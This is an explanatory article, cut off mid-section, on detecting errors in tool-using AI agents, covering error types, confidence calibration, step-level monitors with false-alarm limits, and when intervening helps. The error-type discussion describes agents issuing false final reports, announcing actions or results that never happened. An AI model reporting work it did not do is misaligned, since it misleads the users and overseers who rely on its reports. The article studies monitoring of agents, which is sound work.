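# Detecting errors in AI agents that use tools and critique their own work

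## How a tool-using agent works and where its errors arise

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task in steps. A language model alone only produces text, so engineers give it tools, such as a search engine, a database query or a payment system, and run it in a loop. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, software executes the call, and the result goes back to the model as text. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches its step limit. Companies use agents to write software, handle customer requests and look things up. Agents make mistakes in all of these jobs, often without any error message. Error detection means trying to notice, during or after a run, that a step has gone wrong or that the whole run will fail.

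### The loop and its record

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of e-commerce agents, write the loop as three equations. At step t the agent A has the user's query q, the history so far h_t and the set of tools T. It chooses an action, the environment E returns an observation, and the harness, the software around the model, adds both to the history:

a_t = A(q, h_t, T)

o_t = E(a_t)

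h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (a_t, o_t)

The history starts empty. An action can be a tool call, a piece of reasoning or the decision to stop. The third line matters most for error detection because the loop appends each result to the history, right or wrong, and every later action depends on it. Many agents add self-critique, in which the model rereads its own plan or draft before it answers. In the equations, this is one more reasoning action, produced by the same A from the same h_t.

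Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. A run's trace is the full record of its outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software logs, lists what a trace can hold, including the messages in order, each tool's name, the arguments and result of each call, the reason the model stopped generating and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The list also has a field for an evaluation score, but a separate evaluator has to supply it because the agent's ordinary loop does not assess whether a step was right.

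### A refund that goes wrong quietly

In this invented example, a shop allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. On 20 September 2026 a customer asks for her money back on an $80 kettle, and the agent takes five steps.

1. The agent calls the order-lookup tool with the order number. The tool returns the item, the price and the delivery date, 09/08/2026. The shop's database puts the day first, so the kettle arrived on 9 August, 42 days ago.
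2. The model takes the date for September 8, works out that 12 days have passed and concludes that the policy allows a refund.
3. The agent calls the refund tool with the right order number, an amount of $80 and a valid reason code. The tool returns "status: processed".
4. The model reviews its work. The order exists, the amount matches the price and 12 is less than 30, so it approves.
5. The agent tells the customer that her order was inside the refund window and that the money is on its way.

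An error message appears only when software checks a condition and the condition fails. In this run, the lookup tool checked that the order number existed, and the refund tool checked that the order was real and that the amount did not exceed the price. Neither tool checked the 30-day rule, which the shop had written only into the agent's instructions. The model applied the rule correctly but to the wrong date. When it reviewed its work in step 4, it started from a history that already contained the words "12 days have passed".

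*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), an analysis of a business agent, states that many defects are "structurally invisible to the process that created them" and can be found only when the system rereads the result by an independent path. Here, a few lines of code that fetched the delivery date in an unambiguous format and counted the days would be enough.

An outside check also has to test the right thing. Anthropic's sample checks for a refund agent include whether the database records the refund as processed and whether the refund call is for no more than $100. The invented run passes both. To catch the mistake, a check would have to compare the database with the correct end state, which has no refund. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026), a framework for testing models in realistic interactions, makes that kind of comparison. It has a failure class for runs in which the agent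 called the right tools in the right order but wrote a wrong identifier, date or time into the system. A shop serving a live customer usually can't make this comparison because, unlike a test designer, it doesn't know the correct end state in advance.

### Kinds of error

Errors can enter the loop at five points. The table gives an invented version of each for the same refund task.

| Kind of error | What it could look like | Does an error message appear? |
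|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | The agent issues the refund first and looks up the order afterwards | No |
| Wrong or invented call | The agent refunds order 1042 instead of 1024, or calls a "waive deadline" tool that the shop does not have | For the missing tool, yes; for the wrong order, only if order 1042 does not exist |
| Faulty tool result | The lookup tool returns the delivery date of another order | No |
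| Misread result | The model takes 9 August for September 8 | No |
| False final report | The agent announces a refund that it never issued | No |

Errors in tool calls can be mechanical or semantic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, lists seven types from an earlier benchmark, ToolScan: too few calls, repeated calls, wrong argument values, wrong argument names, wrong argument types, nonexistent function names, and badly formatted output. A harness can check names, types and format against the tool's schema, which specifies what the tool accepts, and can reject a call to a nonexistent tool before anything runs. However, a wrong value of the right type passes these checks. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents whose tools change over time, calls this a "semantic parameter error" and includes swapped identities and wrong dates among its examples.

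For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 170 failed runs from 11 task settings by hand and labeled each by the first failure from which the agent did not recover. Their percentages work out to 52 runs lost to a misread tool output, 41 to a departure from the instructions or the plan, 17 to invented information and one to an invalid call. Invalid calls may rarely ruin a run because they trigger an error message, which the agent can read and act on. The sample is mixed in age and kind. The 39 retail runs came from GPT-4o, now an old model, and misreadings made up 21% of the failures there, compared with about a third in the other three groups.

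How common misreading appears to be depends as much on the labels as on the agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assigns 1,430 traces to a broad class of failures in using tools or evidence, and tags only 14 of them as a misread output. But 715 of those traces carry the tag for failing to retrieve evidence or to match it to the right entity or question, and another annotator might well call some of those misreadings. The claim that misreading is common therefore holds for the labelling scheme of Barke and colleagues, and the 31% can't be assumed to apply to another system.

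Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of faulty tool results in a controlled experiment. They cut recorded runs of nine e-commerce workflows at 167 chosen points and gave ten recent models the same history in three versions. One version contained the correct value, one an open failure, and one a plausible wrong value in the right format, which they call a silent error. In one of their examples, a profile tool labels a viewer of local football videos "blockchain" because one of the videos mentions fan tokens. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the open failure, and 28% to 40% with the silent error.

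The models noticed between 21% and 34% of the silent errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at both noticing errors and completing tasks, but it still completed barely half as many tasks as it did with correct values. The models noticed 34% of shifted numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. The test was also easier than a real shop would be, because calling the same tool again returned the correct value, whereas a tool with a lasting fault would return the same wrong value again.

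A false final report differs from the other kinds of error because it is a mismatch between what the agent says and what happened. Anthropic separates the trace from the outcome for this reason. An agent can write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the refund example, the agent did send the money, as it reported, but the order was outside the refund window. Other agents report results that no tool returned.

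Researchers often call all of this hallucination, but papers define the word differently. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses it broadly, for fictitious or erroneous operations that arise inside the agent, whether in its reasoning, actions, perception, memory or messages to other agents. By that definition, the misread date is a hallucination, but a wrong date supplied by the database is not. Barke and colleagues distinguish invention, meaning content that no input or tool output supports, from misreading. This narrower usage is more helpful for detection because the two errors require different checks. A program can catch an invention by searching the trace for a source and finding none. A misreading does have a source, so the program has to compare the source's meaning with the model's interpretation.

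### Errors that sink a run and errors that do not

An agent can notice and correct its own mistakes. For *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs from two public benchmarks and found 381, or 7.6 per run. They counted one error in each run as critical, meaning that it occurred at the earliest step where a correct action, with everything before it unchanged, could have turned the failure into a success. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 205 (62%), 104 persisted to the end of the run, and 22 stayed in place but did no harm. In one harmless case, the agent counted two search results when there were four, but no later decision used the number.

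So if an alarm went off at every local error in these runs, about 60% of the alarms would be for something the agent fixed or never needed. (The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many errors a successful run contains.) Repair also uses up part of the run. Qi and colleagues still treat an error as a possible cause of failure if the agent needed more than half of the run to fix it, because little room then remains for the rest of the task. Some actions can't be repaired from inside the loop. In the refund example, the agent could have rechecked the date between steps 2 and 3 with one tool call. After step 3 the shop's money is gone, and even a perfect detector that reads the finished trace can only help prevent the same error with later customers.

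### Five kinds of signal

The first kind of signal is the model's own uncertainty, which software can read from the probabilities it assigns to its output or obtain by asking the model. Outside checks compare a step with something independent of the model's account of it, such as a database record, a schema, or a program that recalculates a number. In an example from Barke and colleagues, an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, and a generated check recounts them from the tool's response.

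In self-critique, the model that did the work also checks it. Zhang and colleagues tried a mild version, a prompt that told three models to doubt every tool result before using it. With the prompt, the models noticed more silent errors and called the source tool again more often, but the gains in completed tasks were modest, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more than without it. Alternatively, a second model that did not do the work can read the trace and judge it.

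Structural signals measure features of a run such as its length, the order of its actions, repeated calls and retries, without examining its content. By these measures, a run in which an agent calls the same failing tool nine times would look abnormal, but the refund run would look normal because it consists of one lookup, one refund, one review and one report.

In *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper from Google, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that fluent writing hides functional failure, since an agent can justify a step in good prose while passing made-up arguments to a tool. This is a reason to look beyond the text of a trace. The paper reports no experiment, but the refund agent's tidy review in step 4 is an example of the problem they describe.

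### Measuring a model's uncertainty

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation and model access required by the four common ways to measure how unsure a model is.

Token probability is the most direct measure of a model's confidence in its answer. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one regardless of content. Correcting for length reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

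Entropy also accounts for the other candidates. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability of each candidate. If the model gave 0.97 to "September" and 0.03 to "August" in step 2, the entropy would be about 0.19 bits, which is close to certainty. An even split between the two would give 1 bit. High entropy does not necessarily mean there is a problem, because a model may also spread its probability over several acceptable actions.

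Both of these measures require the model's probabilities, which a closed commercial service may not provide. Stated confidence requires only text, because the prompt asks the model to add a number to its answer. This takes little extra compute and works with any model, but models tend to give high, round numbers.

Confidence can also be estimated from text by measuring how often repeated samples agree. If the harness runs the same step ten times and eight samples choose September, the confidence is 0.8. More samples take more compute, and someone has to define when two samples agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so researchers often group the samples by meaning and then compute the entropy over the groups, which is called semantic entropy. Actions are harder to group because different database queries may return the same rows, and identical calls may return different results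 if the environment has changed between them.

All four measure the model's uncertainty, which can be low even when the result is wrong. A model that always puts the month first would read the date as September 8 in all ten samples. And if the database held the wrong date, the model could read it correctly and with justified confidence, but the refund would still be wrong.

### Scoring a signal

A confidence number is calibrated if it matches the frequency of success, so that, for example, 70% of runs with a confidence of 0.7 succeed. Research on agents often uses three scores.

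Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts runs into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A perfect score on either measure is zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that failed runs tend to have higher confidence than successful ones.

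The five invented runs below, three successes and two failures, show how much the scores can differ. Three forecasters each assign every run a probability of success, and the ECE uses two bins, split at 0.5.

| Run | Outcome | Varied forecast | Constant forecast | Overconfident forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 | success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 3 | failure | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
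| 4 | success | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 5 | failure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| ECE | | 0.04 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score | | 0.148 | 0.24 | 0.328 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.5 | 1 |

Three successes and two failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. The varied forecast orders five of the six correctly, a fraction of 0.83, and misorders only runs 3 and 4. Its Brier score is 0.148, the average of the squared differences 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04.

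The constant forecast gives every run a 0.6 probability of success. Because 60% of runs succeed, it is perfectly calibrated, and it stays so on new runs as long as the success rate doesn't change. But since every run gets the same score, its AUROC is 0.5 and it can't be used to decide which run to stop. The Brier score does reflect this defect. Lin, Lan and colleagues cite a standard decomposition of that score into three parts: miscalibration, the ability to separate easy cases from hard ones, and a remainder fixed by the base rate. The constant forecast scores zero on the first two, so its Brier score of 0.24 is entirely the remainder, 0.6 × 0.4.

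The overconfident forecast has the opposite fault, in that it ranks the runs correctly but its probabilities are too high. They average 0.95 while only 60% of the runs succeed, and its Brier score is the worst of the three. But it puts both failures below all three successes, so a shop that sent every run under 0.95 to a human would catch both failures and no successes. Ranking is enough for choosing the riskiest tenth of runs to review. A rule such as "issue the refund automatically if the chance of error is under 5%" needs calibration because it relies on the probability itself.

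ECE also depends on the bins the evaluator chooses. With five bins of equal width instead of two, the varied forecast's ECE rises from 0.04 to 0.16 on the same five runs. The effect is smaller in real studies, which have more runs, but Lin, Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

All three scores require knowing how each case turned out. A test can usually determine the outcome of a whole run. The correctness of a single step is often unknown, because whether an action was right may depend on what happens afterwards. Even perfect calibration at every step does not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the run.

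## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the run

The simplest way to estimate confidence in a run is to multiply the confidence in each of its steps. An agent that is 95% sure of each of 20 steps would then have a 36% chance of getting them all right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin et al., August 2026) proves that this product can be too high or too low even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. It also measures the error on real runs of up to 50 steps.

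### Two steps and one coin

The proof uses an agent that takes two steps and needs both to succeed. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent reports a confidence of 0.5 for each, which is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying these confidences gives the run a 1/4 chance of success. But suppose a single coin toss decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the run never succeeds. The agent reports the same two numbers either way, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right in both cases.

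What the product leaves out is the correlation between the steps. For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With the coin, ρ is either 1 or −1, so the second term adds or subtracts 1/4. For two steps at 0.9 with a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045, and the run succeeds with probability 0.855 instead of 0.81. No correlation could move this probability below 0.8 or above 0.9, so assuming independence causes only a small error for two reliable steps, but the error can become much larger over many steps. With three or more steps, knowing the correlation between every pair is not enough to determine the run's probability of success.

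In agents the correlation is usually positive, because each step builds on the history of earlier steps. The misread date in the refund example led to errors in the decision, the payment and the final message. When errors cluster in the same runs, more runs are error-free than the product predicts.

### Multiplying the right numbers

Multiplication does give the exact answer if each factor is a conditional probability:

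R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here R is the probability that all T steps succeed, and q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the example with two steps at 0.9, q₁ is 0.9 and q₂ is 0.855 / 0.9 = 0.95. Step 2 succeeds 95% of the time after a success and 45% of the time after a failure, which averages to 90%. The simple product uses this average, which includes runs where step 1 failed, although those runs cannot be free of errors.

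An agent can't simply report q_t, because it may not know whether its earlier steps were right. Researchers can estimate q_t from recorded runs, but the number of usable runs falls quickly as t grows. If the risk of a first error is 5% at every step, only about 135 of 1,000 runs reach step 40 without one, and the estimate for step 40 depends on those runs alone.

Lin and colleagues also derive how far each conditional probability lies from the ordinary success rate p_k of the same step:

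q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

R_{k−1} is the probability that all steps before step k succeed, and ρ_k is the correlation between that event and success at step k. The last factor grows as error-free runs become rare, so even a weak correlation matters late in a long run. The sum of the sizes of these gaps is an upper limit on the error of the product of success rates. This limit is useful for short runs. In a 20-step run where each q is 0.9, however, a constant correlation of about 0.13 raises the limit above 1, which makes it uninformative.

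### What counts as a successful step

All of this assumes that someone can label each step a success or a failure. An evaluator can reasonably ask either whether the step achieved its local goal or whether the run could still succeed after it. In the refund run, step 2 (misreading the date) fails the first test, and step 3 (paying the right amount) passes it. Step 2 passes the second test because the agent could still have rechecked the date, but step 3 fails it because the run could no longer succeed after the payment.

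Labels of this second kind partly solve the coin problem. If heads makes step 1 achieve its goal but guarantees that step 2 will fail, the run is lost as soon as the coin lands, so step 1 counts as a failure and a confidence of 0.5 in it is no longer calibrated. However, nobody can tell from a single step whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the same problem as forecasting the whole run.

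Local goals are easier to check, but multiplying the confidence in each step assumes that one failed step ruins the run. Agents often retry or repair failed steps. If a search times out and the agent repeats it, the run contains a failed step but may still succeed. The hand-labelled runs in the previous section contained hundreds of errors that agents later fixed. Adding ten checks with a confidence of 0.98 each would also lower the product by 18%, even if the checks made success more likely. Lin and colleagues therefore limit their proof to agents that cannot recover from a failed step.

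### How far off the product was

One experiment measured the error from multiplying step confidences by having Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, answer chains of four unrelated questions with known answers. A chain succeeded only if all four answers were right. The four setups used either school mathematics or trivia, with the questions in either one shared context or separate ones, and each setup had 150 chains. Across the setups, the model's stated confidence averaged between 0.90 and 0.98, but it answered only 73% to 79% of the questions correctly. Multiplying its confidences predicted that 65% to 91% of the chains would succeed, but only 29% to 42% did.

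Only one setup, mathematics in a shared context, showed a measurable correlation between errors (0.089), and its confidence interval barely excluded zero. In that setup, the product of the stated confidences was 0.840, the product of the true accuracies was 0.372, and the actual success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore raised the forecast by 0.468, and ignoring the correlation lowered it by 0.048. However, the questions were unrelated, so one error had little chance to cause another.

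ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs there across 134 games, with a limit of 50 steps per run. A planner built into the environment computed the remaining distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that distance. After 20 steps, 62.2% of the runs still had no wrong steps, while multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave 49.0%. After 50 steps, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%, so the product was about half the actual share.

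Some of this correlation could come from hard games, in which every step is more likely to fail. But it remained positive when the researchers compared repeated attempts at the same game, which suggests that errors carry over from one step to the next. Its size depended heavily on the labeling rule. It was 0.035 under the lenient rule above and 0.395 under a rule that required strict progress. With a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only the stricter rules gave a clear correlation.

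Overconfidence makes the product of the step confidences too high, while positive correlation between steps makes it too low, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger. Some researchers estimate how uncertainty passes from step to step, and others train a model to give one confidence for the whole run.

### Calibration at checkpoints

Another option is to ask the agent, at every step, how likely it is that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose a score for such forecasts, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. When a run ends, the evaluator pairs each forecast made during it with the final outcome. The pairs from all runs go into bins by forecast, as in ordinary ECE, and

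TC-ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

where n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. A run with six steps contributes six forecasts, all with the same outcome. No one has to label individual steps, which avoids the problem of deciding what a successful step is.

Pooling forecasts from all steps can hide errors, because errors at different steps can cancel. Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.7 chance of success at step 1 in 100 runs, of which 80 succeed, and at step 30 in another 100 runs, of which 60 succeed. Across all 200 forecasts, 70% of the runs succeed, so the bin's gap is zero, even though the agent was underconfident at step 1 and overconfident at step 30. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap at each step: the average forecast minus the success rate among the runs that reached that step, with a positive gap meaning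 overconfidence.

They applied both measures to ALFWorld and to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require evidence from more than one article. On HotpotQA, the agent could search for an article or give its answer, and had at most six steps. Each model attempted the same 300 questions. In the table, "early" means the first two steps on HotpotQA and the first ten on ALFWorld. "Late" means step four onwards on HotpotQA and the last ten of the 50 steps on ALFWorld.

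| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four combinations became more overconfident towards the end. The late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 forecasts, since most of its runs were short, but the two ALFWorld figures come from many long runs. In the first row, the average forecast at step 1 was 0.49, and 66% of the runs succeeded. At step 6 the average forecast was 0.45, and only 2 of the 15 remaining runs succeeded. A TC-ECE of 0.125 does not show this change.

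Correcting the forecasts afterward did not solve the problem. Fitting a single correction curve to all the HotpotQA forecasts from Qwen2.5-32B lowered TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks close to perfect, but raised the gap at step 6 from 0.320 to 0.414. Most forecasts come from early steps, so the curve mainly corrected those.

A similar pattern appears when a model reasons in text without tools. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the calibration error of the model's token probabilities rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

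### Stated confidence against a step counter

On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit, so a run that reaches a late step is more likely to fail. As a baseline, Lin and colleagues built a small statistical model that predicts success from only the current step number.

On ALFWorld, the baseline beat stated confidence on calibration, Brier score and ranking for both models. Its AUROC was 0.755 on the Qwen3.5-9B runs and 0.768 on the Llama runs, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the models' own forecasts. The Llama forecasts tended to rank failed runs above successful ones, so trusting them would have been worse than ignoring them.

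The results on HotpotQA were less clear. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did (AUROC 0.591 against 0.562) but were less well calibrated, and neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's runs were so short and alike that the step number ranked them no better than chance (0.495). Gemini's stated confidence ranked them better, but its TC-ECE was more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's. Gemini was the only frontier model in the study and was not tested on ALFWorld, the long task, so the result there may not hold for stronger models.

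The Llama runs also produced a nearly constant forecast like the one in the previous section. The order of the model's forecasts was so uninformative that the best correction replaced nearly all of them with the overall success rate, which was 11% when every checkpoint counted once. The corrected forecasts had a TC-ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498. Judged by calibration alone, they would have been the best of the four forecasts tested on those runs.

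A fair baseline can use only what is available during the run. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that took exactly three steps and in 13% of those that reached a sixth step. A detector that uses the final length of a run will therefore look accurate in a study, but in live use that length is unknown until the run ends.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each good step. The chance that a run of 40 good steps passes without an alarm is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. About 87% of such runs therefore trigger at least one false alarm, and the average is two per run.

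Alarms in real runs are rarely independent. The share of clean runs with an alarm can be as low as 5% if the alarms cluster in the same few runs, and can approach 100% if they are spread out. Dividing the run's false-alarm limit by the number of steps keeps the run within that limit however the alarms are distributed. For a limit of 5% per run over 40 steps, each step gets 0.125%. But a threshold that strict will miss many real errors, and the method requires knowing the maximum length of the run.

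Calibrating the scores at every step does not directly determine how often a monitor flags successful runs, as *E-valuator* (2025) points out. *E-valuator*, a method for monitoring agents, treats the run as one statistical test that continues from step to step. After each step, the monitor computes how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. In successful runs, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 in a successful run is at most 1 in 20. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that an alarm set at 20 therefore flags at most 5% of successful runs, whatever their length.

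The guarantee requires the true ratio, but the monitor has to estimate it from past runs. In the *E-valuator* tests, a rule that applied the inequality directly stayed within its limit on medical questions but exceeded it on HotpotQA and a mathematics set, probably because of estimation errors. The full method, which also uses recorded runs to set the threshold, stayed within the limit on every dataset.

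A simpler approach is to record the highest score that each healthy run reaches and set the threshold so that only 5% of those runs exceed it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also sets its threshold from healthy runs and a fixed allowance for false alarms. This works as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones.

### Whether stepping in would help

Even a correct alarm doesn't settle what to do. An operator might stop the agent, ask the customer a question or hand the task to a stronger model, and any of these could help, change nothing or make things worse. Lin and colleagues adopt a quantity called intervention advantage:

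A_i(h_t) = E[U | do(i), h_t] − E[U | continue, h_t]

U is the value of the result, and h_t is the history so far. The formula compares the expected value of making intervention i now with that of letting the agent continue. For example, two runs might each have a 40% chance of failure, with success valued at 1 and failure at 0. In one, the agent has opened the wrong file, and a hint would raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%, an advantage of 0.3. In the other, the agent may have sent an email to the wrong person. A hint can't undo that, so its advantage is zero. A rule that intervenes above a certain risk of failure treats both runs the same way.

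The timing of a warning also matters. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and stated confidence in the action at that step was about 0.85 for both models. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error. Yet only 10% of the Qwen runs with an error and 8% of the Llama runs with one succeeded, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps used to undo the error. A warning near the end of such a run might be correct, but the agent would have few steps left to act on it.

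*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) tested the difference between risk and advantage. The researchers replayed recorded ALFWorld runs up to a chosen step and tried alternative actions from the same state to see what an intervention would have changed. They then trained two controllers with the same inputs and the same type of model, one to predict failure and the other to predict the benefit of intervening. The average loss compared with the best available choice was 0.51 for the first controller and 0.09 for the second. Recalibrating the failure score could not have achieved this reduction, because recalibration changes the scores without changing their order.

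In a live test on 300 new tasks, the controller could hand a run to a stronger model. The version trained on the benefit of intervening did so in 35% of tasks, and the agent succeeded in 45%. When the controller instead handed over runs it predicted would fail, it did so in 48% of tasks, and the agent succeeded in 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where interventions had less room to help.

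An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple test. Let p be the share of runs that fail without help, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The intervention does more good than harm only if pr is greater than (1 − p)d, or equivalently if

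p > d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues 30% of failing runs and ruins 20% of successful ones, it helps on average only when the probability of failure is above 0.4. For an agent that fails in 30 of 100 runs, intervening every time would rescue 9 and ruin 14. A detector helps by directing interventions to riskier runs, but the rescue rate r and the ruin rate d still have to be measured. The paper recommends a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the intervention. If d is larger than r, the paper suggests running the task several times and choosing the best result instead.

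The rescue rate also depends on the kind of failure. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) compared interventions across nine benchmarks and four models and found that feedback mainly repairs failures that leave a visible signal. The refund run left no such signal.

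## Predicting failure from how confidence changes during a run

Multiplying the confidence in each step does not give the confidence in the whole run, so some researchers fit a model to recorded runs with known outcomes. The model predicts success from a set of numbers that describe the confidence during a run.

The simplest way to summarize confidence during a run is to average it, but an average can hide a brief drop. Mao (2026) illustrates this with two seven-step runs in *Thesis Proposal*, a plan for research on tool-using agents. In the successful run, confidence stays between 0.88 and 0.97 and averages 0.93. In the failed run, it falls from 0.95 to 0.61 at step 4, recovers at the next step and still averages 0.88. Flagging any drop of more than 0.25 would separate these two runs, but two runs are too few to show how often failing agents have such a drop.

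*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, January 2026) tested a much fuller description on more than 3,000 runs. Its method, developed at Salesforce, is called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC).

### From token probabilities to a forecast

HTC takes the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens at every step of a finished run and converts them into 48 numerical features in four families.

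| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change across steps | 19 | Average, largest and smallest change in confidence between neighbouring steps; last step minus first step |
| First and last steps | 14 | Average confidence in the first step and in the last step |
| Stability within a step | 10 | How much confidence varies between the tokens of a step, averaged over the run |
| Size of the run | 5 | Number of steps; average number of tokens per step |

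Variation within a step is the standard deviation of the token confidences divided by their mean. For example, a step with four tokens at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same mean as one with all four at 0.75, but its variation is 0.35 instead of zero. The feature therefore picks up the one low-confidence token that the mean obscures.

By the paper's definitions, four of the 48 features repeat another feature under a different name. HTC's entropy measures how evenly a step's total confidence is spread over the tokens the model wrote, unlike the usual entropy, which is computed over candidates for the next token. If the model is equally confident in all n tokens, this entropy is ln n, or 3.9 for 50 tokens and 6.0 for 400, whether the confidence is high or low. The entropy features therefore partly measure how much the model wrote.

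A logistic model then combines the features:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a feature and each w is its weight. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a z of 2 gives 0.88 and a z of −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the model means choosing the weights and the constant b so that the probabilities match the recorded outcomes. The full version uses all 48 features. The reduced version penalises non-zero weights, which left an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. The feature with the largest weight most often described the first or last step, but the ranking of features changed between benchmarks.

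HTC's simple model suits small datasets. With 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its error was lower and steadier than that of neural networks and decision trees.

### Tests on eight benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues used three sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four sets of reasoning problems (MATH500, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam) and GAIA, whose tasks often require planning and several tools. They used 448 questions from GPQA, 165 from GAIA and 500 from most of the other sets. The agent wrote Python code that could call tools such as web search. On SimpleQA, the researchers compared six models, all from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

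Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each run by comparing the agent's answer with the reference answer. It agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked subset, so up to one label in ten may be wrong. This matters most on benchmarks where the agent rarely succeeds, because wrong labels could be about as common as real successes.

The next table gives results for three of the benchmarks, apparently with GPT-4.1. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains questions that are hard even for experts. "Rescaled" means that the researchers adjusted the last-step probabilities with temperature scaling, which fits one number to known outcomes and uses it to move every confidence towards or away from 0.5.

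| Method | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | GPQA ECE | GPQA AUROC | HLE ECE | HLE AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step probability | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last-step probability, rescaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

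The rescaled probability is the fairest comparison for calibration, because it also learns from recorded outcomes. On SimpleQA it was almost as well calibrated as HTC, and on GPQA it achieved most of HTC's improvement. HTC ranked runs better on both benchmarks, by about 0.05 on SimpleQA and 0.10 on GPQA. Rescaling barely changes the order of the runs, so this gain must come from HTC's additional features.

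### How much of the gain is the failure rate

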